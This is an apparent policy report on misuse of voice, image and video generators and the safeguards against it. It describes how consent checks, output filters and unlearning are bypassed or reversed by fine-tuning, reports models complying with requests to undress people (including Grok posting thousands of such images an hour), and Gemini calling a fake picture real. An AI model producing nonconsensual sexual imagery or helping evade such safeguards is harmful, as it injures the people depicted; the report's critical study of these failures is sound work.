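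OpenAI could have given this advice even if it had released Voice Engine, and banks didn't need access to the model to follow it. Delaying the release was useful only if banks changed their systems before criminals had an equally good voice cloner. OpenAI set no target for these changes and did not say how it would judge whether society was ready. Its partners' trials could show that reputable companies followed the rules, but they were poor evidence of what fraudsters would do.

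OpenAI used the interval to build one of the safeguards it had recommended. In March 2024 it said any broad release should include a check that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and its present service has one. It had also proposed a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI's instructions to customers now forbid impersonation but don't describe such a list, though the company may have one it hasn't disclosed.

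### Asking the speaker first

A consent check is meant to ensure that a person has agreed to have their voice copied by a model. The Canadian startup Lyrebird used an early form in the late 2010s, requiring users to say particular phrases. A stranger who had found a speech or an interview online would be unlikely to have a recording of those phrases.

OpenAI now asks for two recordings to clone a voice. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence that gives OpenAI permission to make a synthetic version of their voice. The sentence is available in 16 languages, and the speaker must read it word for word. The other recording is the voice sample, which is 10 to 60 seconds long for GPT-Live. OpenAI rejects the request if the two voices don't match. Google also requires a spoken statement of consent and compares it with the sample.

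But a fraudster could fake the statement with an unrestricted cloner. Given a clip of a chief executive speaking at a conference, VibeVoice could read out the consent sentence in the same voice, and if the clone were good enough, the comparison would find a match. Every free cloner therefore makes the checks on hosted ones less reliable. OpenAI also requires customers to go through its sales team before they can clone anyone. A criminal may find it harder to persuade a sales team and leave a business's details on file than to fake one sentence.

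In October 2025 Hugging Face proposed a "voice consent gate" that makes it harder to pass off an old recording as consent. A language model writes a new pair of sentences for each person. One states that the speaker agrees to let a named model use their voice. The other, which might be about the weather or a morning walk, adds a wider range of sounds. The person reads both aloud. Speech-recognition software compares the words with the text, and the cloning model starts only if they match. It then copies the voice from that same recording, so nobody can give consent in one voice and submit a sample of another.

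Hugging Face recommends accepting sound only from a live microphone, which makes it harder to submit an edited file. It admits that someone could still generate the required sentences with another program. But a person who can already make a convincing clone has less reason to get past the gate, unless the model behind it is much better.

Hugging Face published the gate's code for others to copy and change, and suggests a variation in which the cloner learns from uploaded files after the speaker has agreed. A website can run the gate on its own server, where visitors can't change it, but someone who downloads the gate and the cloner can delete the step that compares the words. Attaching a consent check to open weights therefore helps honest developers, who might otherwise not bother to ask for consent, but it can't stop anyone who wants to avoid it.

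These checks also don't require the speaker to approve what the clone will say. In Hugging Face's demonstration, once a person has read the two sentences, the clone can be used to speak any text. An actor might agree to have their voice cloned for a museum guide and later hear the clone in an advertisement for a dubious investment. A contract can forbid such uses and a host can monitor for them, but the consent recording doesn't prevent or detect them.

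People can also be tricked into providing recordings of themselves. One software developer who commented on Hugging Face's proposal had received requests from near-strangers for seemingly random voice recordings. Another reader thought the gate would at least make such a request more obvious, because the victim would have to say aloud that they agreed to be cloned.

### Can anyone trace a fraud to a model?

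Official investigations show that people use cloned voices to deceive, but they rarely establish whether a particular release made the deception possible. Shortly before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, thousands of voters received automated calls in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. State authorities were investigating when OpenAI announced Voice Engine two months later. The caller almost certainly used a different tool, because Meta had kept Voicebox private, OpenAI had given only a few partners access to Voice Engine's cloning, and VALL-E 2 had not yet been announced. Withholding these models did not prevent the calls, but the case doesn't show whether releasing them would have led to more.

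The most recent official evidence is the November 2026 indictment over the alleged $129 million fraud, and the published account doesn't name the software either. That figure is the alleged total for a scheme that relied on much besides AI, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to voice cloning, let alone to one model.

Sony AI's *Not My Voice*, a study of harm from speech generators, found five recurring patterns: clones of voice actors, fraud against consumers, deepfakes of politicians, imitations of the dead, and "swatting", in which a hoax call sends armed police to someone's home. These patterns help to show who needs protection but not how common each harm is, because a collection of known incidents leaves out any that nobody noticed or reported.

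Even a complete count of voice frauds would not show whether companies were right to withhold their models, because it would not identify what produced each voice. A victim who heard a familiar voice for thirty seconds may have no recording and no way of knowing whether it came from a free download, a paid service or a human mimic. Investigators who obtain a recording may be able to match it to an account, but only if it came from a hosted service. Microsoft, unusually, said that people had misused a specific open model, but it gave no examples or numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether it had found a few tasteless jokes or a serious fraud.

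## What followed when image and video models were published?

Abuse of image generators is easier to trace to a particular model than voice fraud is, because people who adapt an open-weight image model often upload the result to a public website and name the original model, and sometimes the person the adapted version depicts. Researchers can count these uploads and their downloads, but they can't see the pictures people then make on their own computers.

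### Two image generators in 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, a diffusion model that turned a typed description into a detailed and often photorealistic picture. During training, the developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove it, guided by the captions. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, leaving a picture that fits the user's description.

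Photoshop and the face-swapping programs that had been spreading since 2017 took skill or time, or gave unreliable results, as Kamachee and colleagues explain in their history of the technology.

OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights private and at first admitted people from a waiting list. It had filtered sexual images out of the training data and asked outsiders to look for weaknesses. One filter blocked requests for explicit content or for named celebrities, and another checked the finished pictures. Users had to register and say how they planned to use the model, and OpenAI could suspend them. Researchers later got some sexual images past the filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

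Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion that August. The company ran a beta test first, attached a licence and a user agreement, and included a filter for sexual images. These precautions did little to stop abuse, because people running the model on their own computers could ignore the licence and switch off the filter. The company had trained the model on LAION's collection of web images, which contained a lot of pornography, and it published no tests of whether users could make sexual images of real people with the model.

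DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion differed in more than access to their weights, so comparing their records does not isolate the effect of open release. OpenAI had filtered its training data and Stability AI mostly had not, which probably accounts for part of the difference in abuse. DALL-E 2 had also been available for only four months when Stable Diffusion appeared. After that, people who wanted forbidden images had little reason to try to get around OpenAI's filters, so DALL-E 2's good record may be partly due to the availability of a less restricted alternative. Hosting a model does not guarantee a good record. In the winter of 2025–26, people used xAI's hosted model Grok to make thousands of sexualised images an hour.

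### What people gained from the weights

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that image generators have proved useful in advertising, animation, architecture and teaching. Hosted models such as DALL-E and Midjourney can do much of this work, and many artists took them up early on. Stable Diffusion's published weights also let people change the model. For example, an illustrator could fine-tune it on her own drawings to imitate her style, and a company that needed pictures of livestock could train it on photographs of cows. By early 2025, people were downloading the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face about 5 million times a month.

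Publication also helped researchers. Within about two months of Stable Diffusion's release, a team had examined its filter and described ways around it. Without access to the filter, Stability AI's customers would have had to trust that it worked. Other researchers have used open image models to develop methods for removing a model's ability to generate sexual content. These methods alter the model's weights, so outsiders could not have tried them on DALL-E 2.

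Hawkins and colleagues give a rough idea of how people used this freedom. They examined 10,991 adapted versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face and Civitai, a host that specialises in image and video models. About 10% had a name or description that pointed to sexual content or to a real person. The true share is probably higher, because some uploaders disguise what their versions are for, but it still seems likely that most people who adapted Stable Diffusion wanted something harmless. The researchers did not try to measure how valuable the other 90% were to the people who made or used them, and the number of versions is a poor guide to that.

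Some sexual uses are also legitimate. Adults can agree to appear in generated sexual images, or make images of people who don't exist. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make these images as to make abusive ones, so a developer who removes those abilities also prevents the legitimate uses.

### How one model became thousands

At first, people who misused Stable Diffusion mostly made pictures of celebrities. In September 2022, researchers published DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model to depict a particular person or object from three to five photographs. It had innocent uses, such as putting a pet in a painting, but it also let people use a few pictures from social media or a school yearbook to generate images of someone who was not famous.

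People later turned to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that requires fewer computing resources. A model's weights are arranged in large grids of numbers. A grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA leaves the grid unchanged and trains two thin grids, for instance one of 1,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 1,000. These contain only 16,000 numbers, but multiplied together they produce a full-sized correction to the original grid. Training therefore needs much less memory, and people can share the result as a small file, which others add to their own copy of the original model.

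Guides on Civitai suggested that 20 to 30 photographs were enough to make a LoRA of a person, and one video tutorial claimed it could be done in 15 minutes on a good home computer. Small files also let people divide the work. One person could fine-tune an image model to produce pornography that depicted no real person, and another could publish a LoRA that reproduced an actress's face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of female-celebrity LoRAs whose names or descriptions showed they were designed to work with pornographic generators. This was Ovadya and Whittlestone's composition problem, except that ordinary users were combining the pieces on purpose.

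Volunteers built simple interfaces and ready-made settings for people who couldn't program, model hosts distributed the files, and other people turned them into websites and apps that "undress" a person in a photograph, so most abusers never had to combine anything themselves. The research company Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. By then, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, an internet connection and a single photo were enough to target any woman.

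Stability AI had no part in most of these steps and could not have stopped them once the weights were public. But it could have foreseen some of them, because people had been making and sharing face-swapped pornography for five years.

### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted model variants made to depict real people. They collected every model on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check showed that almost all of these were meant to produce photorealistic images of an identifiable person. They found 34,439 models, with about 14.9 million downloads in total. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

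The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

The researchers checked this with a different method, reading the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two families of open models, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 depicted an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women. None of the descriptions mentioned the person's consent.

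Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and the number of celebrity models on Civitai jumped that month. About 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants depicted real people, compared with 29% of the Flux variants. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that Flux made this kind of fine-tuning better and cheaper. This is plausible, but LoRA was also becoming more popular at the time, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

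The host seems to have mattered as well. Civitai had 1,884 of these variants and Hugging Face only 197, though the comparison is rough because the researchers included only LoRAs from Civitai but other kinds of variant from Hugging Face. Civitai's rules forbade showing real people in a suggestive context, but Hawkins and colleagues found that the rules applied to the example pictures on a model's page, not to what the model could produce. An uploader could therefore comply by choosing decent examples.

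That loophole also makes the figures hard to interpret. About 15% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and fewer than one in 200 were tagged for nudity or explicit content. Uploaders had good reason to avoid such tags, so the true share of models meant for sexual images was probably much larger, but it can't be determined from the data. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images. They counted tools for depicting real people, mostly women, and one download could lead to no sexual images or to thousands. Their total also leaves out anything shared privately.

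Hawkins and colleagues found that the models came from only 2,804 accounts. Half of these had uploaded one model each, while the other half, about 1,400 accounts, had uploaded 96% of the models. One account had uploaded 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since tips for all the models totaled roughly $1,500. If the figures are right, Civitai could have removed most of the supply by acting against those 1,400 accounts, though their owners could have come back under other names.

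### Ten open video models

By 2025, video generators had improved enough for Kamachee and colleagues to ask whether they were following the same course as image models. They searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video models with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month and found ten model families. They looked for places where they could count how often people used each family for sexual and for ordinary content. From more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, they chose six Reddit forums (three for general AI art and three for sexual AI content), Civitai, and an archive of Civitai models that existed to evade the site's moderation.

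On Reddit, the researchers counted the search results for each model's name. On Civitai and the archive, they searched with the sexual-content filter on and then off, and treated the difference as the number of sexual listings. They reported each family's results as a percentage of the total for all ten families in that column.

| Model family | Share of ordinary Reddit results | Share of sexual Reddit results | Share of ordinary listings on Civitai and the archive | Share of sexual listings on Civitai and the archive |
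|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 16% | 40% | 41% | 62% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24% | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 9% | 6% | 24% | 16% |
| LTX-Video | 11% | 0.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 4% | 0.2% | 14% | 0.7% |
| The other five | 36% | 8% | 10% | 8% |

Wan 2.x, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62% of the sexual listings on Civitai and the archive. It also accounted for 41% of the ordinary listings, so its general popularity explains much of its lead in sexual ones. Among finished videos on Civitai, Wan's share was above 90% in both categories and only slightly higher for sexual videos.

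Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people used Wan, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video disproportionately for sexual content. Their figures firmly support this only for Wan, which had a larger share of the sexual results than of the ordinary ones on every measure. Each of the other three did so on only one measure. The figures better support the broader finding that a few model families dominated the sexual content. Mochi 1 hardly appeared in it, although anyone could download that model too, so publishing weights evidently doesn't lead to the same amount of sexual use for every model.

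These figures all count search results, which the researchers used as a proxy because looking for abusive videos would have been unethical and possibly illegal. They had to assume that models often used for sexual content are also often used for sexual deepfakes. That is reasonable, but a sexual video may show an invented person or a consenting adult. Model names such as "Cosmos" also cause errors because they can appear in posts about something else. The archive may have repeated models that were still on Civitai. The survey covered English-language sites, but in one study that Kamachee and colleagues cite, 53% of the people in sexual deepfakes were South Korean singers and actresses.

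In May 2026, the same team searched Civitai and Hugging Face for coded terms that abusers use in model names and found more than 29,000 matches. One of the terms was "realistic", so the matches may include models unrelated to abuse and would need to be checked.

The developers published very little that could help outsiders interpret the results. None of the ten reports on these models mentioned a staged release or a test of what the model could do once fine-tuned for sexual content. Alibaba's report on Wan contained one sentence about removing sexual images from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, from the team behind CogVideoX. The researchers read only documents in English, so some developers may have said more in Chinese.

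### Counting the abuse itself

Child-protection organisations count abusive material more directly. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. This is a fourteenfold increase, but the 2024 figure includes material like written guides to grooming children, and companies may have become better at noticing and labelling AI material.

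The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts search for child sexual abuse material online, found 13 photorealistic AI videos of child abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues give this as a rise of 26,362%. The percentage is large because it starts from only 13 videos. Finding another 13 in 2024 would have halved it to about 13,000%. The absolute numbers are alarming enough, and they are minimums, because analysts don't find every video.

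More thorough searching probably explains some of the increase in both counts. It is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,440 in a year when video generators became much better and Wan became free to download. But the charity's totals don't show how many of the videos were made with Wan, another open model or a hosted service.

Surveys avoid the problem of detection because they don't depend on how hard a company looks. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexual deepfake. These figures don't show how many people were depicted, since a thousand students at a large school can hear about a single incident, and "experienced" could cover seeing such an image as well as appearing in one. They do suggest that the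 victims are no longer mainly famous people.

Together with the history of the tools, the evidence is strong that open image models made this abuse easier. People published variants designed for it and named the open models they had used, and these variants were downloaded millions of times. It is much less certain how much of the total abuse the open models caused, because no one knows how many such images existed before 2022 or how many people would have used a hosted service instead.

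### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In May 2025, under pressure from card payment processors, Civitai banned models that recreate real people. It gave uploaders a short time before removing their models. It deleted at least 50,000, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Some of Civitai's users had started saving the models before the ban took effect. Hundreds of them joined a chat group to coordinate, and they uploaded copies to Hugging Face under names that did not indicate the contents. People could not find the copies by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity, but a separate website listed where each one was. In July, 404 Media's reporter compared that website with two University of Zurich researchers' list of deleted models and found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

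The ban probably put off casual users far more than anyone willing to join the group. The 5,000 copies were about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, and they were harder to find than the originals, which Civitai's search page had displayed with example pictures. The group's members were still uploading in July, so the number of copies probably grew.

Hugging Face was slow to respond. Hawkins and colleagues read its rules as forbidding any content published without the consent of the people it represents, while 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people. The rules did clearly ban sexual content made without consent and any sexual content involving minors. Transformer nevertheless found a model for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. The model had been on the site for almost five months. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said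 the company was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. After Transformer sent a list of addresses, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others, and it did not ban the people who had uploaded the most.

### An audit of Hugging Face in 2026

Hugging Face also lets people run models without downloading them, through small web apps called "Spaces" that users write and anyone can open in a browser. The site had 1.5 million Spaces by July 2026. A Space can provide hosted access to a model with open weights, and Hugging Face can switch off any Space that runs on its servers.

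Researchers at the European non-profit AI Forensics tested how well the company used that power. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that they began with the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

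The researchers then used a language model to read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. This method could have missed some safeguards, because the language model may have made mistakes and because a safeguard trained into a model's weights doesn't appear in a Space's code. But the test of the nine leading tools suggests that such hidden safeguards were uncommon.

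To learn what people wanted from these tools, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual. Visitors could upload a picture and describe the change they wanted, but the Spaces always returned an error message instead of generating an image. In a week, the researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the requests into categories, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

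The researchers classified about 790 of the requests (73%) as sexual. Of these, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests concerned a minor. Recognisable people made up only 3.6% of the requests, which fits the view that abuse has moved from celebrities to private individuals. But the researchers could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

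Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they expect openly sexual Spaces to attract even more such requests. They may be right about those Spaces, but the figure could be too high for ordinary ones. To protect visitors' privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that would identify them, so the 1,081 requests might have come from a thousand people or from far fewer who kept trying. An error message also gives people a reason to reword a request and try again. People who only want to remove the background from a photograph can use ChatGPT or Gemini, while people those services have refused must look elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that many people try to use these tools for abuse, but weaker evidence of what share of Hugging Face's users they are.

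AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its findings before publishing them. Hugging Face responded publicly in *WIRED*, and US Senator Margaret Hassan summarised the response two days later in a letter released by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). The company acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, and what exactly had stopped it. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children had referred the findings to the European Commission and two national authorities.

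The company's technical argument has some force, because users write the code for their own Spaces, which do thousands of different things, and a single filter might break many of them. But Hugging Face doesn't need to read every request to find out which tools will digitally undress a stranger. In a 5 August update, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can do this. The first audit suggests that it would flag most of the leading image editors, including many whose authors never intended them for abuse. Hugging Face would then have to choose between removing popular tools and requiring their authors to add a filter.

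## Which safeguards hold in published and in hosted models?

If Hugging Face required the author of an image-editing tool to add a filter, the filter would work only while people used the tool on Hugging Face's servers. Anyone who downloaded the underlying model could run it without the filter. A developer who publishes weights therefore needs safeguards that are part of the weights and hard to undo. A company that hosts a model can use simpler safeguards because its users can't tamper with them, but the company must be willing to use them.

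### Filters and licences

Stable Diffusion's filter was a separate program that checked images after the model had generated them. Kamachee and colleagues point out that users could turn it off by changing one setting, without making the model any worse at generating images.

Stability AI couldn't enforce the model's licence against people it couldn't identify. A ban on intimate images of real people might deter a company selling an app under its own name, but not an anonymous teenager.

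Filters and licences still have some use. A filter spares honest users from pictures they didn't ask for, and a licence term gives a model host a clear reason to remove a variant.

### Leaving sexual images out of the training data

A developer can instead remove sexual images from the training data. The model then learns little about naked bodies, so a person who wants sexual pictures has to collect examples and fine-tune it, or find somebody who has already done so. This makes abuse more laborious, but Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a model to produce such images.

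Stability AI's models provide the best evidence on how much removing adult content from training data helps. In November 2022, three months after the first Stable Diffusion, the company released version 2.0, trained on images from the same LAION collection after software had removed adult content. SDXL followed in July 2023. Its technical report doesn't describe what happened to sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI had resumed including them.

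They counted each generation's sexually tagged variants on Civitai and gave the ratio of sexual to ordinary variants. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Generation | Sexual images in the training data | Sexual variants | Ordinary variants (approximate) | Sexual share of all variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Mostly left in | 37,075 | 75,700 | 33% |
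| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | Not disclosed, probably left in | 19,015 | 27,600 | 41% |

Version 1 had about 200 times as many sexual variants as version 2. It also had about 80 times as many ordinary variants, so most of the difference arose because hardly anyone adapted version 2 for any purpose. The sexual share of variants was about half as large for version 2 as for version 1. Searches for sexual pictures on Civitai similarly returned 128 results for version 2 and at least 179,345 for version 1.

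Some said that people avoided version 2 because of its filtering. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't generate sexual content. Another complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which would have put off people with no interest in pornography. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model's design and the community's preferences may also have contributed. Version 1 was still free to download, so anyone who disliked version 2 could keep using the older model.

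The comparison is therefore good evidence that people seldom used the filtered model for sexual images, but weak evidence that filtering reduced the total number of such images, because people who wanted them could still use version 1. Stability AI would probably have prevented more abuse by filtering the first version, when there was no equally good free model to go back to. But the effect might have been smaller than the table suggests, because people would have had more reason to add the missing ability and share the modified model.

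If Stability AI did go back to sexual training data, it may have concluded that filtering drove away too many users. A developer that filters while others don't can lose its users without protecting many victims.

Filtering can also be too weak. Alibaba reported that it scored all of Wan's training data for sexual content and removed what was inappropriate, yet Wan had the largest share of sexual listings on Civitai. The company didn't say what score led to removal or how much it removed. A lenient threshold could leave thousands of explicit videos in the data, so without these details, a developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence that the filtering worked.

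Filtering training data works better against some kinds of deceptive media than others. A developer can leave out pornography, but a useful image model must be trained on pictures of people. Ordinary pictures of faces, suits and envelopes are enough for it to generate an image of a politician taking a bribe. Removing celebrities from the data helps a little, but users can supply photographs of anyone missing from it.

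### Removing an ability after training

Developers can also try to remove an ability from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. *eval-unlearn* (2026), a system for comparing these methods, sorts them into three groups. Some train the model further so that it stops responding to a concept such as nudity. Others calculate a single change to the weights. The rest leave the weights unchanged and steer the model away from the concept while it generates an image. This last approach offers little protection in a published model because users can leave that step out.

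Undoing a change to a model's weights is harder than switching off a filter, but such changes rarely remove a concept completely. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that these edits are only approximate because they adjust the model around a concept. A request that refers to the concept in a different way may still work. Researchers therefore measure leakage, which is how often they can still get the edited model to produce the supposedly removed concept.

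Unlearning methods vary widely in how well they resist attack. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested four methods for removing nudity against an attack that uses the model's weights. The attack succeeded 76% of the time against a method called ESD, about 20% of the time against two others, and less than 3% of the time against the best. The researchers then changed how each method chose the random noise from which the model starts a picture during training. This reduced the attack's success against ESD to 23% and also helped the other three methods. A developer who says only that it "used unlearning" could have used any of these methods.

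Even the method with less than 3% leakage may not be safe to publish, because this attack leaves the weights unchanged, while people who download a model can fine-tune it. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) used ESD to remove Vincent van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned the model on 20 pictures in that style. The model relearned the style within 100 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. This was hardly more work for an attacker than fine-tuning a model that had never unlearned anything.

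Their own method, GIFT, tries to make a model resist such retraining. It alternates between two kinds of training. In one, the model practises on harmless pictures in the normal way, so that it stays useful. In the other, it receives harmful examples, and the program adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

−E + βN

E is the model's error on the harmful pictures, and a larger error makes the total smaller. N measures how far the signals inside the model are from random noise, and β sets the weight given to N. The second term is there because a model can give bad answers while its inner layers still hold the information needed for good ones. Fine-tuning could then quickly restore the good answers. Turning the inner signals into noise is meant to destroy that information.

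GIFT completely blocked the model from learning van Gogh's style for about 600 steps of fine-tuning. After that the model began to reproduce the training pictures, but it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. GIFT worked better against pornography. When Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned the model on explicit images, it produced noise or failed pictures after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. The model could still learn harmless subjects.

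Kamachee and colleagues accurately cite this as resistance to up to 2,500 steps, but testing stopped there, so nobody knows whether the protection would have failed at step 2,600 or step 50,000. The attack also used only a few dozen images, and a determined group could collect thousands. Abdalla and colleagues worked on a model from 2022, protected it against one concept at a time, and say that their method doesn't guarantee immunity. The result is promising for an image model, but it is too early to rely on it for a 2026 video generator.

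Making a model resist harmful fine-tuning can also damage it. An earlier method called IMMA also blocked sexual fine-tuning, but Abdalla and colleagues found that it made the model much worse at learning harmless things. Kamachee and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that existing methods hinder harmful fine-tuning without significantly affecting ordinary use. That seems true of only some methods, which matters to developers who want people to build on their models.

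### Why the test has to include fine-tuning

Testers usually send a model requests and check its output. This is a fair test of a hosted model, because its users can do little else. But suppose two models have been edited to remove nudity, and each generates 1,000 test pictures without any. If one relearns it after 100 steps of fine-tuning and the other after 2,500, the second is safer to publish even though their scores are the same, and a developer would have to fine-tune both to find this out.

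*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) judges success mainly by how long a model takes to relearn what was removed. Its tests first count how many of 1,000 generated pictures contain nudity and check whether the model can still draw ordinary objects. The researchers then retrain the model, using the original, unedited version as a guide, to see how quickly the nudity returns. This test is harsher than many real attacks, because a sensible developer would not publish the unedited version alongside the safe one.

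The developers of the ten video models that Kamachee and colleagues surveyed disclosed no such test, and little else.

| Safeguard against sexual deepfakes | Models for which developers mentioned it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sexual training data | 2 of 10 | One sentence about Wan, and an email about unspecified filtering for CogVideoX |
| Unlearning or resistance to tampering | None | Nothing |
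| Testing for sexual content | 2 of 10 | A passage on Cosmos, and an email about unspecified tests of CogVideoX |
| Testing after harmful fine-tuning | None | Nothing |
| Staged release | None | Nothing |
| Licence terms against intimate images made without consent | 5 of 10 | Two sections each for Stability AI's two models, and a sentence or a bullet point or two for the others |

Licence terms were the most common safeguard and are among the easiest to ignore. Developers may have taken more precautions than they reported, since describing precautions opens them to criticism.

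The table doesn't show why people used some models for sexual content far more than others. Mochi 1's developers mentioned none of these safeguards, yet the model rarely appeared in the results for sexual content. Wan dominated those results, although its developers included a sentence about filtering. Mochi 1 may have been harder to run, worse at drawing people or simply less fashionable. Until developers say what they removed and tested, outsiders can't tell which precautions work in practice.

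### Watermarks and signed records

Some safeguards help people recognise a fake afterwards but don't stop the model from making it. For a simple watermark, a company could randomly divide a picture's million pixels into two equal groups and keep the division secret. It would then make every pixel in one group brighter by one unit, on a scale from 0 to 255, and every pixel in the other group darker by one unit. Viewers wouldn't notice the change. In an unmarked picture, the average brightness of the two groups usually differs by less than about 0.2 units. In the marked picture it differs by about 2 units, which software can easily detect if it has the list of groups. Real watermarks are more elaborate, so that they survive cropping and editing.

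A signed provenance record is a note attached to the file. It names the program that made the picture and includes a short code calculated from the picture's contents. The company signs the note with a secret digital key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public one. If someone changes the picture, the code no longer matches. Many companies use a common standard, C2PA, for these records.

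A watermark is evidence that a picture came from a particular company's tool. A valid signature shows that the company vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since. Neither is evidence that a caption is true, and a missing mark doesn't show that a picture is genuine. Taking a screenshot removes the signed record, because the screenshot is a new file.

Google opened a public website for checking images for its watermark, SynthID, in October 2026. Novak (2026) reported in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the site recognises only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Novak also used Google's tools to make a picture of President Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Google's chatbot Gemini labelled the picture a real photograph of the two men to which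 someone had added Grimace. This is a single example, but the mistake is a bad one because it gives a person who doubted the picture a reason to believe it.

Other chatbots have had similar trouble. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested popular ones between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026), who worked on the study, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most could not identify AI-generated images, sound or video, even when they had made the file themselves. Some developers mark their chatbots' output, so part of the problem may be that the chatbots don't check for the marks.

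People who run published weights at home can leave out the marks or remove them, as Tse and colleagues warn. Honest users have little reason to do this, but a forger does, and can also choose a model that never added marks. As more companies label their output, people may start to trust unlabelled pictures more than they should.

Labels also do little for victims of intimate imagery, who are harmed even when everyone knows that the picture is fake.

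### Grok at the turn of 2026

The worst documented failure of a hosted image tool involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. From late December 2025, users increasingly replied to photographs by asking Grok to undress the people in them. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly, often where the person in it and their followers could see it.

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that Grok's account posted on X over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She estimated that about 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That would be roughly 160,000 in a day. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per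 hour on X* (2026). Oh's highest count was 7,751 in one hour on 8 January.

These figures exclude images people made privately in Grok's own app or on its website. They may also include some images that harmed nobody, because "sexually suggestive" is a broad category and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave a higher estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them showing children, according to *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*. That averages more than 11,000 an hour, well above Oh's peak, so the two counts must have differed in coverage or in their definition of "sexualised".

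Users didn't have to defeat strong safeguards to do this, because Grok put few limits on sexual images and xAI had deliberately allowed its video tool to make sexual content. Grok was also free and gave users an audience, whereas someone using a downloaded model has to install it and find somewhere to post the pictures. A hosted tool with weak rules can therefore be more dangerous than published weights, at least for a while.

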